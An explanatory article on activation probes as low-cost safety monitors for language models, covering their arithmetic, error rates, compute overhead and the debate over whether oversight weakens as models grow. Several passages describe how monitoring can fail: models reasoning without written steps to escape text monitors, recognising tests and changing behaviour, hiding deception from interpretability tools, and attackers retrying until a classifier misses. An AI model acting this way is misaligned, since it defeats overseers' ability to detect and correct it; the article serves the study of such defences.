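# Activation probes as a safety tool whose cost stays low as AI models grow

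## What is an activation probe?

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text, to estimate whether the text has some property, such as harmful intent. Companies and researchers use probes mainly for monitoring. When a probe gives a high score, the system can block a chatbot's reply or check the conversation more closely. Google runs probes in its commercial products, and Anthropic has built them into the safeguards for its Claude models. A probe adds very little to the cost of running the monitored model, which computes the activations anyway. This low cost makes probes relevant to a wider dispute about whether safety engineers lose their advantages over AI systems as the systems become larger and more capable.

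### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens. A token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about four characters, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Most current language models are transformers, which are neural networks built as a stack of layers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vector through the layers. Each layer computes a result from the current vector and information from other tokens' vectors, then adds that result to the current vector. The glossary of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a prediction of the next token.

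In a typical chatbot, a token's vector can include information from all the earlier text but not from later text. The word "shot" starts out as the same vector in "flu shot" and "warning shot", but after a few layers the two vectors differ because each now contains information from the word before it.

In probing, an activation is the vector a model produces at one layer for one token. Llama-3.3-70B, the open model studied in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025), has 80 layers, and each of its activations contains 8,192 numbers. A conversation of 1,000 tokens therefore produces 80,000 vectors, or about 655 million numbers. No engineer chose what any of these numbers represent. A probe reduces some of these numbers to a single score.

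### The linear probe

The simplest design, and still a common one, is the linear probe. It scores an activation vector *h* by one weighted sum:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*. The expression w·h is the sum of the numbers in *h*, each multiplied by its weight. Adding the constant *b* shifts this sum up or down to give the total *z*. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts *z* to a number between 0 and 1. A total of zero becomes 0.5, large positive totals approach 1, and large negative totals approach 0.

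Suppose activations had only three numbers, and the probe had weights w = (2, −1, 4) and constant b = −2. For a token with activation h = (0.9, 0.3, 0.7), the weighted sum is 1.8 − 0.3 + 2.8 = 4.3, and adding the constant gives 2.3. The sigmoid of 2.3 is 0.91, so the probe rates this token as very probably harmful. For a token with h = (0.2, 0.8, 0.1), the weighted sum is 0.4 − 0.8 + 0.4 = 0, adding the constant gives −2, and the score is 0.12.

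A real probe does the same arithmetic on longer lists. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) tested two probes. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the smaller one has 3,584 weights because it reads only one layer, while the larger one reads every layer and has 100,352.

The weights come from labelled examples. Engineers collect texts known to be harmful or harmless, run them through the monitored model, store the activations, and label each text 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. A fitting procedure then adjusts *w* and *b* to make the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The usual measure of disagreement is cross-entropy loss, which is −ln(p) for a harmful example and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one, where p is the score. Confident mistakes increase this loss heavily. A harmful example with a score of 0.91 adds only about 0.1, while one with a score of 0.12 adds 2.1.

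Suppose the second token above, which scored 0.12, came from a text with the label 1. The standard fitting method, gradient descent, adds a multiple of (label − p) × h to *w* and the same multiple of (label − p) to *b*. Here label − p is 0.88, so a multiple of 1 changes the weights to about (2.18, −0.30, 4.09) and the constant to −1.12. The same activation now scores 0.37 instead of 0.12. Fitting repeats such steps, usually much smaller ones, over thousands of examples. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues fitted the probes in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about building biological weapons.

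Fitting changes only the probe, not the monitored model. This separation goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), who introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* as a way to study image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network. They also pointed out that the fitting problem is convex, so the procedure cannot get stuck in a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

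A linear probe can work only if harmful and harmless activations fall largely on opposite sides of a flat boundary, which the method does not guarantee. Any probe may also learn a feature that happened to separate the training examples instead of the property the engineers wanted to detect. For example, McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which the text indicates that significant harm might follow. One of their probes flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when they deleted the word "emergency".

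### From token scores to one verdict

The formula gives one score per token, but an engineer needs a decision about a whole message or conversation. The labels also usually describe the whole text rather than marking which tokens are harmful. The engineer therefore has to choose how to combine the scores, and this choice matters more than one might expect.

A ten-token message with a harmful span in the middle might get probe scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1. Averaging the scores gives 0.34, and taking the maximum gives 0.9. A third method is the exponential moving average, in which each new value blends the current score with the previous value. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues weight the two equally, start from zero, and take the highest value reached. For this message the values are 0.05, 0.08, 0.09, 0.09, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.45, 0.27, 0.19, so the final score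 is 0.80.

We can compare that message with a harmless one in which a single token scores 0.9 by accident, and then lengthen both to 1,000 tokens by adding harmless text around them.

| Text | Mean | Maximum | Peak of moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens, harmful span of three | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 10 tokens, one stray high score | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 tokens, harmful span of three | 0.102 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
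| 1,000 tokens, one stray high score | 0.101 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The mean separates the two short messages well enough, but in the long ones the harmless text dilutes the harmful span and the difference nearly disappears. The maximum doesn't depend on length, but a single stray token can raise it as much as a harmful span can. The moving average handles both problems better, since it rises high only when several high scores come close together. It is also convenient for scoring a reply while the model is still writing it, because the computer has to keep only one number in memory between tokens, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

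The moving average does worse on real data than in this example. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes for cyberattack requests on very long prompts, where the harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The probe that used the mean missed 99% of the long attacks. The moving average missed only 1.7%, but it wrongly flagged 13.6% of the long harmless prompts, against 0.5% for the mean. The longer a prompt is, the more chances there are for a few high scores to cluster by accident.

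No single rule for combining tokens suits every property. For high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from the plain mean and two kinds of weighted average. One of these, the attention probe, learns from the training data how much weight to give each token. Their explanation is that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it. A probe that read only the last token did consistently poorly on the same task.

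### Thresholds and error rates

Someone must set a threshold to turn the combined score into a decision, and the classifier then flags any text that scores above it. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it misses.

If a probe with a threshold of 0.6 flags 20 of 1,000 harmless test messages and misses 15 of 100 harmful ones, its false positive rate is 2% and its false negative rate is 15%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 might reduce the flagged harmless messages to 5 (0.5%) but increase the missed harmful ones to 40 (40%). Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so engineers need a better probe to reduce both.

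The false positive rate has to be very low because harmful requests are rare. If a service handles a million conversations a day and 100 of them are harmful, a false positive rate of 1% produces about 10,000 false alarms a day, compared with at most 100 correct ones. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore set thresholds for many of their tests so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

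To compare probes without choosing a threshold, researchers often use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. The curve plots the share of harmful cases caught against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. Suppose three harmful messages score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the twelve possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless message, the harmful message scores higher in all except the pair of 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1. Wu and Wei report 1 minus AUROC, which they call probe error and which is about 0.08 in this example.

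A classifier with a high AUROC can still be useless for deciding which messages to block. If it scores five of 100 harmless messages above all 100 harmful ones, and the other 95 below them, its AUROC is 0.95. But any threshold low enough to catch a harmful message also flags those five harmless ones, so at a false positive rate of 1% the classifier catches nothing. Milder versions of this problem occur in real results. The best probes of McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC above 0.91 on data unlike their training data, but at a false positive rate of 1% the best of them caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model tested. For this reason, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, report the share caught at a 1% false positive rate alongside the AUROC, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues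 use a variant of AUROC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

### How a probe differs from an external classifier

The main alternative to a probe is an external classifier, a separate language model that reads the text and classifies it. Engineers can prompt an existing model with the conversation and an instruction to classify it. McKenzie and colleagues did this by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to two answers, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes. Engineers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on labelled examples until it works as a dedicated classifier.

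An activation probe uses activations that the monitored model has already computed, and adds only a weighted sum of them. An external classifier has to process the text from scratch, running every token through the layers of a second language model, though possibly a small one.

A probe depends on the monitored model in ways that an external classifier does not. If the activations do not distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one, no choice of probe weights can separate them, though a separate model might still detect the difference. A probe also works only on the model whose activations it was trained on. Wu and Wei point out that each new model needs a new probe, as does each new kind of harm, with fresh labels to train it. Someone who runs a prompted classifier can often just rewrite the prompt, and can apply the classifier to any model's output without access to that model's internals.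 Only people who can read the activations can use a probe, which for a commercial model usually means the company that runs it.

Some designs fall in between. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained a copy of the monitored model's last layer as a classifier, which takes the output of the earlier layers as its input. It uses more compute than a probe because it runs a full layer for every token, but it reuses nearly everything the model has computed.

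## Why might safety advantages shrink as models grow, and what would count against that?

Engineers can read a model's activations, an advantage nobody has over a person suspected of lying. They can also restart a model from the same state as often as they like, test it without telling it, and read the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Abilities like these, which help engineers make a system safe, are called affordances. Some researchers expect them to get weaker or more expensive as models become larger and more capable. This section calls that view the "shrinking-affordance thesis". The label doesn't come from the literature, and the argument below combines claims that different authors have made separately.

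1. Safety work on current models relies on a set of affordances.
2. Each affordance depends on a property that current models happen to have. Reading a model's reasoning, for example, helps only while the model needs to write its reasoning down.
3. Models tend to lose these properties as they become larger and more capable.
4. Engineers do not develop replacements fast enough.
5. Therefore, the more capable a model is, the less engineers can do to make it safe, or the more they have to pay for it.

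Few people dispute that safety work relies on affordances. They disagree about how much the affordances are worth and whether growth really erodes them.

### Access and understanding

In late 2023 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published *AI is easy to control*, an essay that put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They called neural networks "white boxes" because engineers can read and change every number inside them and, in Belrose and Pope's view, analyse them at almost no cost. Parents can't do this with a child's brain and must rely on rewards, punishments and example. Belrose and Pope expected this advantage to last, arguing that each generation of controllable AI could help control the next, "even to very high levels of capability".

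Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, agreed that engineers have this access but denied that it gives them understanding. If a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, an engineer can look up every weight and activation involved, yet might need decades to explain why the answer wasn't "banana". If an airplane tends to pitch left in low air pressure, its designers can usually find the reason fairly quickly. Another reply to the essay, *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, makes the same distinction. It treats access to the weights as a reason for hope, but one that the slow pace of interpretability research undermines. (Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs.)

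Belrose answered that engineers don't need most of this understanding. Gradient descent costs little and doesn't require knowing how the network works, and she thought it would be enough to align AI systems well.

Activation probes give Belrose's answer some support, at least for detection. Engineers can fit a probe using stored activations and labels, without knowing how the model represents harm. But Byrnes's objection still applies when a probe makes a mistake, as the one that relied on the word "emergency" did, because an engineer who can't explain why a probe works has little basis for predicting where it will fail.

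Commenters on Byrnes's post also questioned how far the optimistic argument extends. Sam Marks agreed that access is a real advantage, but asked whether Belrose and Pope had in mind models around human level or models much smarter than any human. He was optimistic only about the former. Ryan Greenblatt questioned the claim that each generation can help control the next. The claim holds if each generation can make sure that its successor shares human aims, but it doesn't clearly hold if each can only monitor its successor closely enough to prevent a catastrophe, because the monitoring might fail once models take on tasks that humans cannot oversee. A probe is a form of monitoring, so even a very good one would provide only this weaker kind of control.

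Byrnes also expected the most powerful future systems to keep changing their own weights as they learn on the job, unlike the language models of the time. This would cast doubt on any earlier test of such a system, and on any probe, because engineers fit a probe to the activations of one version of a model. Kaj Sotala objected that most of what we learn about a person remains valid after they read the morning newspaper. A probe might likewise keep working after small changes to the model, but we can't tell from this argument alone how many.

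### Reasons to expect decline

In a 2019 post, Evan Hubinger described interpretability researcher Chris Olah's conjecture about how easy models are to understand as they become more capable. Under this conjecture, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are harder, because they have only confused versions of the concepts they need. As models approach human performance, their concepts become crisp and recognisable, so the models get easier to understand again. Beyond human performance, models may rely on increasingly alien concepts, and interpretability may break down.

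Olah's curve is a sketch that isn't based on measurements, but it affects how we should interpret measurements of probes. If probes improve with model size up to today's models, that would fit both the optimistic view and the rising part of Olah's curve, so we still wouldn't know which is right about much more capable models.

However, a probe can work without full interpretability, as long as a simple boundary separates the activations produced by harmful texts from those produced by harmless ones. A model whose concepts are unfamiliar to humans may still have to distinguish a question about making a vaccine from one about making a weapon, if only because the two call for different answers. A probe for that distinction could keep working even if researchers could not explain the model as a whole. This argument is weaker for properties such as deception, which may not correspond to any single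 distinction that the model needs for its tasks.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 against relying on interpretability to find deception. He had once accepted the argument that a deceptive AI can easily fake its outputs but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. He now objected that its supporters overlook flaws in interpretability as deep as those in tests based on outputs. A model can spread one concept over many neurons, and the tools for recovering such concepts make errors and leave things out. Researchers also have no independent record of what a model is computing to check their findings against. They can find signs of deception, but to show that there are none, they would need to know how much of the model they have to understand, which might be 90% or 99.99%. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations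 so that the tools cannot read them.

Some of these problems affect certain probes more than others. Engineers can check a probe that detects requests for help with weapons against texts that people have labelled, which gives them an independent record. They often lack such a record for deception, because the label depends on what the model knows and intends. The difficulty of proving a negative affects every probe, because a low score may mean that the text is harmless or that the probe has missed something.

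Nanda still recommended probes as a first layer of monitoring that uses few resources and triggers more intensive checks. He thought that even an unreliable signal is useful if it fails in different cases from the other layers. But he doubted that any current approach would be highly reliable against AI far smarter than humans, a standard he tentatively set at a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He had limited confidence in this view, partly because AI systems that do research themselves might find better methods.

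*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes a December 2025 post in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team judged that most of the field's tools already cope badly with the behaviours that now matter most. The team meant behaviours involving large models, complex environments, independent action and long chains of reasoning, all of which have become more common as models have improved.

The broadest case that oversight might decline comes from *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from leading AI developers, government, non-profit groups and universities, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis. They asked which properties of AI systems make oversight possible and how those properties might disappear, and they identified more than twenty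 ways this could happen, including the following.

| What overseers use | What it depends on | How it could weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Models reason in text that people can read | New designs move the reasoning into the model's internal state |
| Actions | Harmful actions look harmful | Models take on tasks that people find hard to follow |
| Tests before release | Models behave in tests as they do in use | Models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour |
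| Memory | Models store notes and exchange messages as text | Models store memories as vectors, or keep updating their weights |
| Activations | Models represent things in ways people can interpret | Further training changes the concepts, or models form non-human ones |

The report considers "white-box" methods, which examine a model's internal representations, a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. It makes a partial exception for linear probes, which developers have started to use in some commercial products. More advanced methods remain experimental. The experts disagreed about how far models will develop non-human concepts and how much this would matter. Olah's curve leaves a similar question unanswered.

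The AISI findings are forecasts based on expert judgement. In the report's ratings, "likely" means a 55–75% chance that a problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research, and the ratings do not cover systems far beyond human ability. The report forecasts decline unless developers act to prevent it. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, describes existing techniques as working largely well on today's systems. In a post introducing the report, Taylor took a similar view of the present but warned that overseers may be "playing on easy-mode".

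Measurements since then support part of the forecast. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties they track are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One is a model's need to write its reasoning down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they control what they write. The researchers call these imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

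This is good evidence that one important safety advantage is shrinking. The loss matters because in 2025 Nanda considered reading a model's reasoning an easier way to improve safety than interpretability. But the evidence concerns monitors that read text. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical monitor as an advanced AI agent that reviews another agent's actions and written reasoning. A model that stops writing out its steps still has to compute them, and a probe can read the activations that computation passes through.

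Probes might also escape the trend for a more general reason. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that a monitor working only from text must be capable enough to supervise the model it watches, whereas a white-box tool can build on the model's own representations. If a larger model makes finer distinctions, a probe may be able to use them without growing as much in size or sophistication as the model does.

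### Cost, accuracy and reliability

Whether an affordance "scales" can mean several things, and an affordance may do well in one respect and badly in another.

Cost relative to the model, the easiest to define, is the cost of using the affordance divided by the cost of running the monitored model. An external classifier that must be nearly as capable as the model it monitors has to grow with that model, so its relative cost stays roughly constant. If an affordance's cost grows more slowly than the model's, its relative cost falls. Wu and Wei noted that each new model needs a new probe, so a fair account also includes the labels and the engineers' time.

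Most experiments measure accuracy on known kinds of harm, meaning those for which engineers have labelled examples. Engineers can fix the false positive rate at, say, 1% and compare the false negative rate across models of different sizes. The test cases come from a fixed collection, and nobody chose them to defeat the classifier being tested.

Reliability is the false negative rate when someone or something is trying to raise it. The opponent may be an adaptive attacker, meaning a user who changes tactics in response to the defence, or it may be the monitored model itself. Reliability can fall while accuracy improves. Suppose a classifier misses a fraction *m* of harmful requests, and an attacker rewords a request *k* times. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one gets through is

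1 − (1 − m)^k

If a classifier misses 5% of attacks, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. If the miss rate falls to 2% on a larger model, that chance drops to 33%. But if better AI tools let the attacker make 100 attempts instead of 20, it rises to 87%, so the service is less safe even though the classifier is more accurate. These figures are only illustrative, because real attempts aren't independent and a company can ban an account after a few suspicious messages.

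### What a counterexample would have to show

Taylor and colleagues claim that current oversight as a whole is likely to degrade without intervention. A single affordance that doesn't shrink as models grow is compatible with that claim, though it would refute the stronger claim that every affordance shrinks. To count against the weaker claim, probes would also have to replace much of the oversight that other affordances, such as reading a model's reasoning, provide now.

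Probes would be a full counterexample if neither their share of the running cost nor their false negative rate on known harms, at a fixed false positive rate, rose over a wide range of model sizes, including the most capable models. This would also have to hold against opponents who become more capable along with the models, including a monitored model that tries to hide what it is doing. The comparison should use the same probe design and test data throughout, since otherwise better engineering could look like an effect of scale.

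Probes would be a partial counterexample if, as models grow, they kept their low relative cost and their accuracy on known harms, but their reliability fell or remained unknown. This would refute the claim that every affordance becomes either more expensive or worse at finding familiar kinds of misuse. Affordances might still fail against capable opponents, which is what worries Nanda and AISI most. Low cost alone would not be even a partial counterexample, because a classifier that flags conversations at random is also cheap at every model size.

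Both standards concern the trend, and a safety advantage that holds steady as models grow can still be inadequate. A probe that misses 30% of harmful requests at every model size has an advantage that doesn't shrink. But if larger models can help users do more damage, a miss rate that was acceptable for a weak model may be unacceptable for a strong one.

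## How much computation does a probe add as the model grows?

A linear probe does a tiny fraction of the monitored model's arithmetic, and this fraction falls as the model gets wider. The probe's running time and memory use are harder to predict because they depend on how engineers build it into the software that runs the model.

### Counting the operations

A linear probe scores an activation vector of width *d* by multiplying each of the *d* numbers by a corresponding weight and adding up the results. This takes about *d* multiplications and *d* additions, or 2*d* operations per token. A probe that reads all *L* layers needs about 2*Ld* operations per token.

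The model does much more computation per token than the probe. Nearly all its parameters are matrix entries, and each entry is used in one multiplication and one addition. A dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, therefore needs about 2*N* operations per token, where *N* is the number of parameters. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) uses this approximation, with a correction for long texts.

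We can estimate *N* by counting the matrices in one layer. In the classic design, the attention part of the layer, which brings in information from other tokens, has four matrices with d² entries each. The feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately, expands the vector to 4d numbers and shrinks it again, using two matrices with 4d² entries each. That makes 12d² parameters per layer, so N ≈ 12Ld². Dividing the probe's operations by the model's gives the probe's share:

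- one layer: 2d / 24Ld² = 1/(12Ld)
- all layers: 2Ld / 24Ld² = 1/(12d)

| Layers (L) | Width (d) | Estimated parameters | One-layer probe, parts per million | All-layer probe, parts per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1,024 | 0.3 billion | 3.4 | 81 |
| 32 | 4,096 | 6.4 billion | 0.64 | 20 |
| 80 | 8,192 | 64 billion | 0.13 | 10 |
| 126 | 16,384 | 406 billion | 0.04 | 5 |

The last three rows use the dimensions that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives for Meta's models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The estimate is too low for the two smaller models, partly because it leaves out the tables that convert tokens into vectors and back.

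A probe needs more computation in absolute terms as the model grows. Between the first and third rows, the all-layer probe goes from about 49,000 operations per token to 1.3 million, a 27-fold increase. But the model's own computation grows 213-fold, so the probe's share falls to an eighth of what it was.

How fast the share falls depends on how designers enlarge the model. If they increase depth and width in proportion, *N* grows as d³, so when the parameter count rises eightfold, the all-layer share falls to half its earlier value and the one-layer share to a quarter. If they only add layers, the all-layer share stays the same, because 1/(12d) does not depend on *L*.

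The figure of 2N also leaves out some of the model's work, so it slightly overstates the probe's share. Comparing each token with *n* earlier ones adds about 2Lnd operations. At a width of 8,192, this equals the rest of the model's work once the text reaches about 98,000 tokens, and the probe's share is then half the figure in the table. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also counts the work of scoring every token in the vocabulary, which matters mainly in small models.

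### Classifiers whose share does not fall

Suppose a company monitors its model with an external classifier one-tenth the model's size. The classifier processes every token once, so it adds 10% to the operations whether the model has 0.3 billion parameters or 406 billion. That is about 1,200 times as many operations as the all-layer probe adds on the smallest model in the table, and about 20,000 times as many on the largest.

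This comparison assumes that the classifier has to grow with the model. A classifier that stayed at 4 billion parameters would add 6% to the computation of the 64-billion-parameter model and 1% to that of the largest, so its share would fall even faster than the probe's. But it may become too weak to supervise the larger model.

Some probes' share of the computation doesn't fall as the model grows. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, tested three probe designs on a model with about 3 billion parameters. The most accurate one contains a small attention mechanism. To save computation, it first shrinks each vector, for example to 1/32 of its width, but it still needs four *d* by *d*/32 matrices for every layer. Those matrices have *d*²/8 parameters per layer, compared with 12*d*² in the model, so the probe's share is about 1% at any model size. Meyoyan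 and Del Corro expect the relative overhead to stay essentially unchanged on stronger models. The share does fall for linear probes and others whose number of weights grows in proportion to *d* rather than *d*².

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, *N* in the formula 2N must count only the active parameters, those that process a given token.

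Meyoyan and Del Corro used two such models. GPT-OSS-20B activates 3.6 billion of its 20 billion parameters per token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B activates 3 billion of 30 billion. Based on the sizes of their probes, an all-layer linear probe would have somewhat under 80,000 weights on the first model and about 100,000 on the second. That is about 20 parts per million of the active parameters on the first and 33 on the second. If the models used all their parameters for every token, the shares would be about 4 and 3 parts per million.

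A probe still adds negligible computation to a mixture-of-experts model, but its share of the model's computation does not always fall as the model grows. If a developer doubles the total number of parameters by adding experts, while keeping the width, depth and number of active parameters the same, the probe's share does not change.

### A published comparison, corrected

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) calculates the computation a probe takes using two of Google's open models. An all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token, while running Gemma 3 4B as an external classifier takes about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

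Their calculation assumes that Gemma 3 27B has 46 layers and a width of 4,096, but Google's own description of the model, *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025), lists 62 layers and a width of 5,376. With these figures the probe takes about 667,000 operations. Their figure for the external classifier is consistent with the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which lists about 3.9 billion text parameters for the 4B model, or about 7.8 billion operations. The classifier therefore takes about 12,000 times as many operations as the probe. This is little more than half the published ratio, but the difference hardly affects the argument. Kramár and colleagues similarly estimate that their probes for Gemini need less than 1/10,000 of the computation of using a language model as the classifier.

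The estimate of 12d² parameters per layer is too low for Gemma 3 27B. Based on Ji's list of matrices, each layer has about 413 million parameters, or 14.3d², mainly because the feed-forward part has three large matrices instead of the two in the classic design. The true share of an all-layer probe on this model is therefore 13 parts per million, slightly below the 15.5 from the formula.

### From operations to milliseconds

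The number of operations in a probe poorly predicts how long it takes to run. A graphics processor (GPU) needs a fixed amount of time to start each calculation and fetch its data, and for a calculation as small as a probe, this time can exceed the time spent on arithmetic.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports timings for an all-layer linear probe on six open models. The probe ran once per request, on the last token of the prompt. It added 0.38 milliseconds on a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.69 milliseconds on one with 70 billion. The larger model had 41 times as many parameters and its probe had 11 times as many weights, but the added time was only about 1.8 times as long.

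According to the paper, processing a prompt typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds. If it takes 10 milliseconds on the smallest model and 100 on the largest, the probe adds about 4% to that time on the smallest and 0.7% on the largest. These percentages are hundreds of times larger than those calculated from operation counts, but both fall as the model grows.

Meyoyan and Del Corro compared their probes with external classifiers that screen each prompt before the model sees it:

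| System | Time per prompt | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B alone | 26.4 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With pooling probe | 29.7 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With scoring probe | 30.9 ms | 6.7 GB |
| With attention-based probe | 40.3 ms | 7.0 GB |
| With ToxicChat-T5 (0.78 billion parameters) | 88.3 ms | 8.0 GB |
| With WildGuard (7 billion) | 100.3 ms | 21.1 GB |
| With Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 123.2 ms | 22.8 GB |

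The pooling probe, which averages the activations or takes their largest values before applying its weights, slowed the system by 12%, and the attention-based probe by 52%. Every external classifier more than tripled the processing time. These percentages would be much smaller in a real chatbot, because the test processed one prompt at a time and had the model write only one token.

A probe adds very little to the computing time of a full-length reply. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) describes three probes that check a 7-billion-parameter model's output for invented facts. The model took about 4.3 seconds to write an answer, and the slowest probe scored it in less than 7 milliseconds.

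The delay a probe adds might depend on how many requests the server handles at once. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives measurements for a probe on the model Ling-3.0-flash with 1 to 32 simultaneous requests. The probe lengthened the gap between output tokens by less than 0.5% throughout this range. When it also processed the prompt, the wait for the first token rose by about 1% to 2%.

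### Moving and storing activations

All these figures assume that the probe runs on the GPU that already holds the activations in memory. Moving them elsewhere can add far more overhead than running the probe. At two bytes per number, the activations of a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 take up 1.3 megabytes per token.

*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) measures software that copies every layer's activations from the GPU to the computer's main memory. A simple method that paused the model for each copy made the first token take 10 to 15 times as long to appear, even at one request per second. The paper's better-engineered library added less than 10% to the time per output token at up to 16 requests per second. An engineer who attaches a probe in the most obvious way could therefore lose the probe's whole efficiency advantage.

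Some probes also need stored information from earlier tokens. An attention probe computes a weighted average over all the tokens so far. Kramár and colleagues show that the software can update this average as each token arrives, without recalculating it over the whole text. The average is a sum of weighted scores divided by a sum of weights, so the software only needs to store and update those two sums. The total work then grows in proportion to the length of the text, not to its square.

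### A thousand probes at once

A company may want separate probes for weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and many other harms. By the formula above, 1,000 linear probes that each read every layer of a model with a width of 3,584 would add about 2.3% to the model's operations (1,000/(12 × 3,584)).

Spanioli and David (2026), in *GateWatch*, measured how probes affect the speed of Gemma-2-9B, which has this width and 42 layers. They ran 1,000 probes on one GPU and recorded throughput, the amount of text the system produces per second, as a percentage of throughput without probes. They compared linear probes, small neural networks and their own design, GateWatch.

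| What the probes read | Linear probes | Small neural networks | GateWatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, last token | 98.1% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| All layers, last token | 95.2% | 84.9% | 97.5% |
| All layers, all tokens | 95.8% | 81.3% | 97.1% |

The all-layer linear probes reduce throughput by 4% to 5%, about twice what the operation count predicts. With so many probes sharing the fixed overhead, the operation count becomes a fairly good estimate of the slowdown.

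The linear probes did this well only because Spanioli and David ran them layer by layer. As soon as a layer finished, the software added its contribution to each probe's running total and discarded the activations. When the software kept all 42 layers' activations until the end, linear probes that read every token reduced throughput by 15% and took up nearly a quarter of the GPU memory that the model uses to store its results for earlier tokens, leaving room for fewer or shorter conversations.

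GateWatch replaces the weighted sum with a short logical rule. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that turns an activation vector into a longer list of features, most of them zero for any one token. People can often describe in words what a feature responds to. A GateWatch probe checks whether a few features are active and combines the results with operations such as AND, OR and NOT. The average probe uses 3.8 features, so 1,000 probes need about 30 megabytes of memory, compared with about 300 for the all-layer linear probes.

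GateWatch achieves these savings with lower accuracy than ordinary linear probes that read a single layer. It averaged 80.5% on 24 text-classification tasks, while the linear probes averaged 83.8%. It also requires a sparse autoencoder trained for each new model. Since a model running 1,000 linear probes already keeps more than 95% of its throughput, GateWatch's main advantage is that engineers can read its rules.

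### Every new model needs a new probe

A probe works only on the model it was trained on, so developers have to train a new one for each new model. Cunningham and colleagues ran their experiments with a probe for Claude Sonnet 4, then built another for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model their production system protects.

Refitting a probe to a new model takes a modest amount of compute. Suppose engineers have 70,000 labelled conversations of 1,000 tokens each. To collect the activations, they run the new model on these 70 million tokens. A service that handles a million such conversations a day processes a billion tokens, so collecting the activations takes about as much compute as two hours of normal operation. This is true for both small and large models, because the compute for collecting activations and for normal operation both grow in proportion to *N*.

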